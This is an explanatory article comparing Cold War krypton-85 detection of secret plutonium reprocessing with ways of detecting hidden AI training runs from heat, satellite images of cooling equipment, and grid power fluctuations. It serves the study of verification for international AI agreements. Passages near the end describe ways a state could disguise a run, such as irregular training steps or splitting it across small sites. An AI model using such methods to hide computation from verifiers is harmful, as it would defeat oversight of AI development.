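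A detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres from Yongbyon, could pick up the krypton on about 15 per cent of the days when the plant was releasing it. That would be about 18 to 27 days over a whole campaign, so the detector would very probably reveal reprocessing, but it would be much less useful for measuring how much was taking place.

According to Schoeppner, Russian intelligence officers installed equipment from the CIA in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang in the mid-to-late 1990s to find out whether North Korea was separating plutonium at Yongbyon. Outside analysts assume the equipment measured krypton-85, but neither government has published the results.

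### Searching at random

A detector in Pyongyang is little help if the plant is somewhere else. Schoeppner describes designs for a small, improvised reprocessing plant inside an ordinary factory, such as a winery or a dairy, that would look no different from its neighbours in satellite photographs. Inspectors would have to search a whole country to find one.

A fixed krypton-85 network is possible, but its stations would have to be about 300 kilometres apart. Covering all the world's land at that spacing would take more than 1,600 stations. If each cost as much as a test-ban station, building them would cost $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion, compared with $40 million to $80 million for 40 xenon stations. Ross and Brander note that the test-ban treaty's list of relevant isotopes leaves out krypton-85 because its background level is high and nuclear explosions produce less of it than of xenon.

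The alternative is to send aircraft or drones to collect air at places chosen at random each day, which also prevents operators from planning their releases around the stations. The chance of success depends on the plume's footprint, the area where its krypton is detectable above the background. If the footprint has area a, the search region has area A, and inspectors take n samples, the chance that at least one falls inside the footprint is:

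p = 1 - (1 - a/A)ⁿ

Schoeppner gives these average footprints, based on computer simulations he made with Alexander Glaser of plumes from plants releasing krypton every day:

| Plutonium separated | Footprint today | Footprint after 30 years without reprocessing releases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg a year | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |
| 8 kg a month | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| 8 kg a week | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |

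In a region of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China, 1,000 air samples give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a plant that separates eight kilograms of plutonium a month. The plant would have enough for a bomb after a month, so inspectors would need about 33 samples a day. Schoeppner's own figure is about 50 a day, for a region where plumes from known plants cause moderate fluctuations. Finding a plant that separates eight kilograms a year would take about 150 samples a day, even with a full year to look, because its footprint is so small.

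Fifty samples a day is over 18,000 a year, more than Bollhöfer's group used to reconstruct almost half a century of European krypton levels. A conventional counter can analyse two to six samples a day, so the laboratories would need 9 to 25 counters. Schoeppner regards this as difficult but possible for a single region. In an earlier paper, *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016), he and Glaser were less hopeful, concluding that only plants separating at least eight kilograms a week could be detected at a feasible cost.

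False alarms would add to inspectors' work. Schoeppner's Middle East simulations count a sample as suspicious if it is more than two standard deviations above the expected level. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of samples containing no hidden emissions would be flagged, or roughly one a day. Inspectors could take a second sample at the same place, but by then the wind might have changed. Kemp and Schlosser's stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms to about nine a year, but it would also shrink the footprint and require more samples.

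In some places, krypton monitoring would have little chance of finding a hidden plant. In 2015, Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker simulated a plant in central France and found that its krypton was masked by releases from La Hague. A simulated plant in the American Great Plains also went largely undetected, because strong, steady winds dispersed the gas. They estimate that plumes from known plants seriously interfere with detection on about 40 per cent of the world's land. A plant in South America was easier to detect, but 100 random samples spread over the world's land would still have had only an 11 per cent chance of finding it, and 1,000 samples a 69 per cent chance.

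A small country is more practical to search. Schoeppner calculates that two or three random samples a day would cover North Korea, and that one aircraft based in a neighbouring country could collect them.

### Bringing the background down

Diplomats have discussed a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons since the 1990s, and much of this research is about how inspectors could verify one. Schoeppner argues that such a treaty should also end civil reprocessing. Fluctuations from fresh plumes would then stop within days, and the krypton-85 baseline would halve about every 11 years. He estimates that inspectors would need 60 per cent fewer samples after ten years and 90 per cent fewer after thirty.

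Trapping krypton at declared plants would have the same effect, so this technology, which Cold War officials feared, could make secret plants easier to find. Operators would have to pay for it, though, and have no commercial reason to do so.

It would be cheaper for reprocessing plants to publish exactly when they release krypton. In August 2023 several German stations recorded high levels, up to 3.81 Bq per cubic metre in Potsdam, and Bieringer and colleagues could link them to La Hague because its emission figures pointed to a busy month. Brander and colleagues used detailed release data from La Hague for 2006 to 2013 to calculate how much krypton the plant should have contributed to each weekly sample. Subtracting that amount could reveal krypton from an unknown source, but they say it is still an open question whether this method could identify a new plant. Schoeppner expects published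 data to reduce the number of random samples needed by only about 10 per cent, even in regions with a high background.

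## What does AI training release into its surroundings, and what have sensors seen?

Making plutonium releases heat as well as krypton. In 1985 Scientific American estimated that reactors producing a tonne of plutonium a year would give off about 3 gigawatts (GW) of waste heat, as much as a US city of 300,000 people. Training an AI model releases nothing radioactive, but it also turns a great deal of energy into heat, which has to leave the building.

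A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It is mostly arithmetic, which many thousands of specialised chips carry out together, often for months. Chips do no mechanical work, so almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. Only a trivial amount of energy leaves the building as signals in network cables. Power supplies, networking equipment and cooling fans also produce heat.

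### How much heat a training run makes

Suppose a run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and lasts 90 days.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run needs about 320,000 chips.
3. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 450 megawatts (MW).

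These figures roughly match Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022. The H100 uses up to 700 watts, half of the example's 1.4 kilowatts. Its maximum speed is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres. The example therefore assumes that the chips average a fifth of their maximum speed. Chips in a real run don't sustain that maximum because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

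Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia's GB200 uses more power than an H100 but does twice as much computing per watt. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site where Meta runs 83,000 GB200s, which works out at 1.8 kilowatts each. The same run would need about 125,000 GB200s and 225 MW.

The general formula is:

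P = Cp/(rT)

C is the number of operations in the run, p the power per chip, r the average number of operations a chip does each second, and T the length of the run in seconds. A run that is ten times smaller, or takes ten times as long, needs a tenth of the power:

| Operations | Length of run | Power with H100s | Power with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 90 days | 450 MW | 225 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 180 days | 225 MW | 113 MW |
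| 10²⁷ | 1 year | 111 MW | 55 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 45 MW | 23 MW |

Slowing a training run does not reduce the total heat it releases. With H100s, the larger run releases about 970 gigawatt-hours of heat whether it takes three months or a year.

Operators can also change how much power each chip uses. A GB200 can use up to 1,200 watts, but Meta's engineers calculated that they would get the most computing out of a fixed power supply by limiting each chip to 80 per cent of that and installing more chips. Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum power would therefore overestimate the heat.

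The largest sites have more than enough capacity for the 450 MW run. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment. Cooling and other needs typically add 20 to 50 per cent, which would bring the site to between 1.5 and 1.9 GW at full load. Average use is usually 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

### How this compares with a plutonium reactor

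The Soviet reactors made about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so making a tonne a year takes 3 GW, the same as the 1985 estimate. The 450 MW run would release as much heat in its 90 days as these reactors do in making 36 kilograms of plutonium, more than four times the IAEA's threshold for a first bomb. With GB200s, the run would release as much heat as they do in making 18 kilograms.

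A Scientific American article argued that 3 GW of heat would be very hard to hide from infrared sensors. It included a thermal image of hot water flowing from two reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, taken from an aircraft at 1.2 kilometres in August 1981. Each reactor gave off about 1.5 GW, roughly what Colossus 2 would at full load. The streams were about 100 metres wide, and one spread into a delta 1,500 metres across when it reached a swamp. Mixing the water into a large river would make it less conspicuous, but the article argued that the effort to conceal it would give clues.

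The argument was reasonable for a programme of that size, though the evidence was an image taken from a low-flying aircraft over reactors whose location was public. A country wanting one bomb a year would be much harder to detect, because making the eight kilograms of plutonium takes only about 24 MW, less than the roughly 30 MW that a single building at Meta's site uses.

The Savannah River reactors released their heat into water, which stayed warm at the surface for a long distance. Data centres mostly release theirs into the air, which is transparent to a thermal camera, so the camera records the temperature of roofs, fans and other equipment instead.

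### Air, vapour, exhaust and noise

A data centre's cooling system carries heat from the chips to equipment outside, usually beside the building or on its roof. Some systems blow air over hot coils. If the air leaves 10°C warmer than it arrived, removing 450 MW of heat takes about 37,000 cubic metres of air per second. The warm air rises and mixes with the surrounding air, and the temperature difference soon becomes too small to distinguish from normal changes in the weather.

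Cooling towers evaporate water instead. Evaporating a kilogram removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so a site that removed all 450 MW this way would evaporate around 16,000 tonnes of water a day. In cool air some of the vapour condenses into a white plume that a satellite can photograph, but in warm, dry air there may be no visible plume.

Some sites generate their own electricity with gas turbines. A simple turbine turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, and most of the rest leaves as hot exhaust, so generating 450 MW on site would nearly triple the heat released there. Wind can carry the carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the exhaust for many kilometres. A site that buys its electricity from the grid produces such exhaust only when it runs its backup diesel generators.

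Of these emissions, noise from fans and turbines travels the shortest distance. In open country, sound from a small source weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is 20 decibels quieter at a kilometre than at 100 metres. The noise can annoy neighbours, but a distant observer could not use it.

### Swings in the grid's load

Changes in a data centre's electricity use can travel much further, because they affect the grid that supplies it. During training, each chip works on its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before starting the next step, so their power use changes together. A step typically takes one to ten seconds.

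Published descriptions differ on how power use changes during the exchange. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike as the network becomes saturated. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a dip as the chips wait for data. It also says that inference (running a finished model) causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step. The pattern could well depend on the hardware and software.

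The swings in power draw can be large. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's power draw at about 100 watts when idle and 700 when busy. Including power-supply losses, the grid has to provide 667 watts more for a busy chip than for an idle one, or 66.7 MW more for 100,000 chips. In the 320,000-chip example, the swing would be about 210 MW. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every chip goes fully idle at the same moment.

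Measurements from the grid are much scarcer than calculations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviewed 160 documents and found that almost all studies of these swings used synthetic load patterns or data from the computers themselves. The best real example is from Dominion, a utility in Virginia, whose year-long record contained a load that rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first thought the grid was unstable, then traced the pattern to a repeating computing workload.

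Dominion also recorded an oscillation at almost 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours. The data centre's owner traced it to the backup power equipment rather than the computing.

Grid companies have begun to limit the swings. Southern Company allows a site to vary its load by no more than 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. In the *Pre-Dispatch* paper's example of 100,000 H100s, the load's main oscillation has an amplitude of about 25 MW, so the operator would have to smooth the load, perhaps with batteries.

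On 22 July 2026, after a fault on one power line, data centres in Dominion's area switched about 3,800 MW of load to backup supplies. The grid briefly had too much power, and its frequency rose from the normal 60 cycles a second to 60.092. All the generators on a connected grid run at nearly the same frequency, so a sensitive instrument plugged into a socket hundreds of kilometres away could have registered the change. A single training run causes much smaller swings, and measuring them reliably probably requires instruments near the site.

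### Thermal images from space

Free thermal images are too coarse to show much detail. Landsat satellites record surface temperature every 16 days at 100 metres per pixel, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat. A large data hall covers only a few pixels. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-backed research team, presented a poster with Landsat 8 thermal images of a data centre in Atlanta, but described the work as exploratory.

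Sunlight also makes the heat from a training run harder to identify. At midday it can deliver about 1,000 watts to each square metre of ground, so half a square kilometre in full sun receives more heat than the 450 MW run gives off. A roof may be hot only because it is dark and absorbs more sunlight. Night images avoid most of this problem.

Commercial satellites can provide finer detail. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to distinguish the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards (SatVu, 2025). SatVu claims the image shows which parts of the site were active. This is plausible, since working equipment is warmer, but the company gave no estimate of power and did not compare the image with the mine's records. A bitcoin mine does no AI training, but like an AI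 data centre it houses many chips that give off heat.

The image was about two years old when SatVu described it as "near-real-time". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took it before its camera failed, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite worked only from June to December 2023. Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026 and is operational, according to the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite*.

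SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* goes further and promises investors "objective, timestamped proof" of when a data centre starts work, from round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". A single satellite in low orbit cannot monitor a site continuously, and thermal cameras cannot see through thick cloud. These claims are not test results, though the company's images may well be useful.

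### Counting fans

The best public estimates of data centres' power come from ordinary satellite photographs. Epoch AI's researchers use them to identify a site's cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They convert this to cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They divide that capacity by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power of the computing equipment, then multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole site.

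Seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, were counted at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, giving a calculated capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites. They estimate that 80 per cent of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They warn that their cooling capacity figures could be off by a factor of two, because the same equipment can remove different amounts of heat depending on how its owner runs it.

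Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The method does not work at all on standard Amazon data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

Other evidence helps catch such mistakes. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The sources included reported power figures and calculations from the number of chips.

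Satellite images suggested that xAI's Colossus 2 site had only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now puts the site well above a gigawatt, so the gigawatt claim was premature.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 the group's list included about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46 per cent, though it could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. The group first learned of many of these sites from company announcements and news reports.

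### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what visible-light images could add to public information about two sites. It left thermal images for future research.

The first site was a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The company announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free European satellite image from the previous day, at ten-metre resolution, showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so the announcement was accurate.

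On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, which workers were still laying in May and June, and the steel frame was nearing completion only around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images make the claim very hard to defend in its ordinary sense. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

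The Ajman study produced dates but did not estimate power. The accuracy of those dates depended mainly on how often satellites had photographed the site, with gaps of up to several months between images.

The second site was the original Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. The Federation identified three electrical substations there. The local utility had given capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, which suggested a similar capacity. The combined capacity was close to the 300 MW total that the utility announced.

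Epoch AI's method, based on the cooling equipment, gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published 300 MW, but its upper end is two-thirds above that figure. The comparison is also not an independent check on the method, because the study's author had helped Epoch AI analyse its images.

Counting gas turbines gave a clearer result. The site's owner, xAI, had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. In July it received a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs that exposed the violation were taken from an aeroplane hired for the purpose, though the Federation says satellite images could also have revealed it. Counting turbines is a very reliable way to establish how many are on site, but not how many are running.

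The Federation concluded that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, because little changes outside once the building is complete. The number of fans shows the most heat a site can remove, but not how much it produces on a given day.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images of fans can sometimes show whether a building is running. A satellite camera may record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so moving blades leave coloured traces in the image. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used these traces to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They also found what looked like condensed water vapour above at least one cooling tower.

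The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for buildings full of AI chips. They estimated that the cooling equipment on four buildings in the other zones could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a lower figure for the power in use. It multiplies the capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of rack space in use across the surrounding district, which reduces 286 MW to about 216. Huawei's buildings might be fuller or emptier than the district average. Only three of the four were running by the end of August 2026:

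| Date of image | Evidence of a newly running building | Computing power in use at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Moving fans | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Moving fans | 170 MW |

Estimating computing capacity from power added much more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably available when each building opened, assuming four months between sale and installation. They concluded that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these could do as much computing as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000.

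They estimate that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI currently lists Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, so Horinger's three running buildings have between 5 and 6 per cent of its capacity.

The heat released by a training run depends heavily on the chips. By the same figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.84, so the same run would release about two and a half times as much heat at Horinger. If the chips at both sites averaged a fifth of their maximum speed, as in the earlier example, the run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost a year at Horinger and about 20 days at Colossus 2.

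## Could heat or power use reveal a secret AI training run as krypton revealed plutonium?

Moving fans at Horinger show that chips there are running, but not what they are computing or for whom. Cold War analysts could learn more from krypton-85, which let them estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated without seeing a plant or even knowing where it was.

Five properties of krypton-85 made this possible. Plants released it unless they had special equipment to trap it, and few other activities produced it. It travelled far from the plant and stayed in the air for years. Its amount also rose roughly in proportion to the plutonium separated. Bomb debris shares most of these properties, but a data centre's heat and electricity use share fewer:

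| | Bomb debris | Krypton-85 | Data-centre heat | Load on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the activity release it? | Yes in the open air, mostly no underground | Yes, unless the plant traps it | Yes | Yes, unless the site generates its own power |
| Do few other activities make it? | Yes | Mostly, though civil reprocessing makes it too | No | No |
| Does it travel? | Round the hemisphere in weeks | Worldwide | Hardly beyond the site | Along the grid, mixed with every other load |
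| Does it last? | Days to weeks in the air | Half remains after 10.8 years | Hours | Only in the utility's records |
| Does its amount track output? | Only roughly | Yes, for a known type of fuel | It tracks energy, not the model's abilities | As for heat |

### What heat and grid load lack

Heat is harder to contain than krypton. Experimental equipment has trapped krypton, but no operator could store the heat of a large training run for long, only choose where to release it. A 450 MW run, the example used earlier, gives off enough heat in one day to warm about 190,000 tonnes of water by 50°C.

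Heat is hard to attribute to AI training because many other activities produce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals among the sites that use around 10 MW day and night. It also cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest mines use up to 500 MW, more than the example run, and, like AI training, they use it to run chips.

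Heat also leaves no lasting trace, whereas krypton-85 builds up in the air for years. The equipment cools within hours after the chips stop, so a satellite image taken the next day shows nothing unusual. An analyst can search older images, but only if a satellite took some during the run. Landsat would pass over the site five or six times during a 90-day run, and cloud or sunshine would spoil some of those images.

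Utilities record electricity use, but a foreign government would need a utility's cooperation, or spies, to read those records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey of the subject, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested measuring the energy that reaches a data centre and using it to estimate the number of computing operations. They warned that these estimates might reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cited economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

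National electricity figures would not reveal a single run, for the same reason that krypton worked poorly in 1951. The United States uses about 500 GW on average, so an analyst who accounted for all known uses to within 1 per cent would still have an error of 5 GW, eleven times the power of the example run. Electricity records are useful only site by site, and the analyst would first have to find the site or search the records of a great many customers.

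### Training or inference?

A large data centre's power use over a day hints at whether it is training a model or running finished ones for users (inference). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect power systems, describes training as a steady load, close to the chips' rated power for days or months. The load from inference rises and falls with user demand. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) puts it at 90 to 100 per cent of capacity in business hours and 45 to 50 per cent between 1 and 5 a.m.

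A steady load is weak evidence of training, because worldwide inference or a smelter could also produce one. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that fluctuations tend to cancel when inference serves users in many time zones. A site that serves several continents may therefore have no quiet hours, and an operator can fill any that remain with non-urgent work.

The faster rhythm of training, as the chips compute and exchange results in step, is more distinctive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could pick this out. The rhythm of a real run drifts, since every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. A test for one fixed frequency would lose it. They borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving frequency:

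1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that piece.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that stays on strong fluctuations without jumping around much.

The score of a path is:

V = (ΣL - J)/36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fluctuation at the chosen frequency to the median, summed over the 36 pieces. J is the number of steps up or down in frequency that the path takes. The program finds the path with the highest score and reports training if V exceeds about 0.91. Inference alone reached that level in 1 per cent of simulated cases.

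The method detected every simulated run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent with no drift, but only 23 per cent with a drift of 0.4 cycles a second. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so an ordinary billing meter would be no use.

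At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods into a single running test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent use.

They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Most failed or wasted a lot of computing time. The most effective made the steps irregular, which hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. The running test still caught 44 per cent of those runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day, but for about one run in eight the evidence never built up, however long the monitoring lasted. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a disguised version of the 450 MW run would need either about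 870 MW or nearly six months. The 93 per cent figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could be quite different for a large run, since the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion.

All the detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real site. Their search also covers only steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Real steps can last up to ten seconds, so the main rhythm of many runs could fall outside that range. A verifier could search lower frequencies by analyzing longer pieces of the power data.

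Other equipment can produce similar power fluctuations. A single Nvidia A100 chip's power use fluctuates at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second because of its own power controls, a range that includes the 0.4 cycles a second of the repeating workload Dominion traced in Virginia. But the controls on separate chips are not synchronized, so across 100,000 chips their combined fluctuation should be roughly 300 times weaker, relative to training, than on one chip. Large batches of inference are harder to rule out because they can repeat in sync, much as training does.

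Kimpson and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that took measurements on real chips, but closer to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second, which let them separate training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's method used the chips' own sensors, read once a second, and reached 98.2 per cent, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads, which were deliberately disguised.

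All of these methods require access to the site, so they cannot reveal a secret training run from a distance, as krypton sampled by aircraft over the ocean revealed plutonium production. They could help to check a data centre whose owner has agreed to inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that checking rules for AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Access is also politically difficult. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, each extra layer of monitoring may expose valuable secrets, while attempts to limit the exposure leave doubts about compliance.

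### From energy to ability

Even if the analysts correctly decide that a site is training a model, they still don't know which one. The length of a training step depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the chips and the network, and the analysts can't separate these factors from the step length alone. 404 Media reports Epoch AI's warning that companies rent computing from each other, sometimes secretly, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not show whose model it is.

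The harder problem is judging what the model can do. A rough formula is:

effective training = energy × operations per unit of energy × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given number of operations. A heat or power measurement gives only the energy, and both of the other terms keep changing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these reduce the energy needed for a given ability by a factor of 4.8 a year. If the rates held, the power needed to repeat the example run's result in 90 days would fall like this:

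| Years later | Better algorithms, same chips | Better algorithms and newest chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| 1 | 150 MW | 94 MW |
| 2 | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| 3 | 17 MW | 4 MW |

The rate of algorithmic progress is a 2024 estimate and very uncertain. Scher and Thiergart expected it to rise if AI took over part of AI research. A secret project might fall behind because it could not discuss its work openly, but it could still use others' published research.

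The ratio of krypton to plutonium depended on the fuel, but for a given fuel it was fixed by physics. A conversion factor from 1951 still worked in 1983, whereas one linking heat or power use to AI training would be badly out of date within a year.

Large sites would still matter, because a developer with more computing can use the same improvements to train a better model. Power use therefore shows who could be ahead at a given moment more reliably than it shows whether someone has passed a fixed level of ability.

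### The case that large sites cannot hide

Many researchers think a secret project big enough to matter would be found anyway. Wasil and colleagues described ten methods of checking an AI agreement, five of which need no permission from the suspected country: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. They considered infrared images particularly promising, because the heat of so many chips is hard to hide. They accepted that any method can fail, and relied on the chance that others would catch what it missed.

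*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, which could help identify it in thermal images. It also says satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the site size, in H100-equivalents, at which detection stops working. The last column below assumes the same speed per chip as the earlier example.

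| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Many such units | 9½ months |

A 10 MW data centre stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program written by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images identified every one above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below 10 MW.

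On these figures, any site small enough to escape detection would need many years for a training run that large sites finish in months. This is a strong argument, but the 10 MW limit is based on cooling equipment, not computing. With GB200 chips, the same 10 MW supports twice as much computing, and later chips will support more.

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate. Epoch AI, which searches for real data centres, warned that it could miss many below 100 MW, ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. But Epoch AI relies on public sources, and an intelligence agency would have more information.

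A large secret site would also need a large staff to keep it running, and any of them might talk. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It concludes that satellites would probably not detect the cluster's heat except in shallow, calm water, but that the ships and factories needed to build and service it would be much more visible. It also concludes that the seabed is an unlikely choice, mainly because training needs constant repairs. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, the 320,000 H100s in the example run would have one about every ten minutes.

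The most optimistic estimate, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is that the United States and Chinese governments could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which reports the estimate, is an essay about the group's scenario in which the two countries jointly control AI. Most of these chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and the governments could trace the others through sales records. The group calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

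This estimate assumes an agreement that does not exist, with far more access than any government has today. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of advanced AI chips in the world at 20.2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is about 300,000, almost as many as in the example run. A hidden project might therefore be large enough to train a powerful model, but the argument is that it could not catch up with everyone else, who would have millions of chips. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that better chips and algorithms would eventually make such an agreement impossible to check.

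### The case that small sites can

Scher and Thiergart doubt that finding data centres would be enough, because a determined government would spread its secret chips over several sites. Developers can divide a training run among sites that exchange results over a network, as Google had already done for its Gemini models. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each replace one site with 100,000. Each smaller site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. They argue that a government willing to break an agreement would divide the run even if that made it 30 per cent more expensive.

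At that penalty, the 20 sites would take about a year to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Each would be below the 10 MW limit, so anyone searching by power use would have to consider many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They agree that detection gets much harder below 10 MW. They do not think anyone can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

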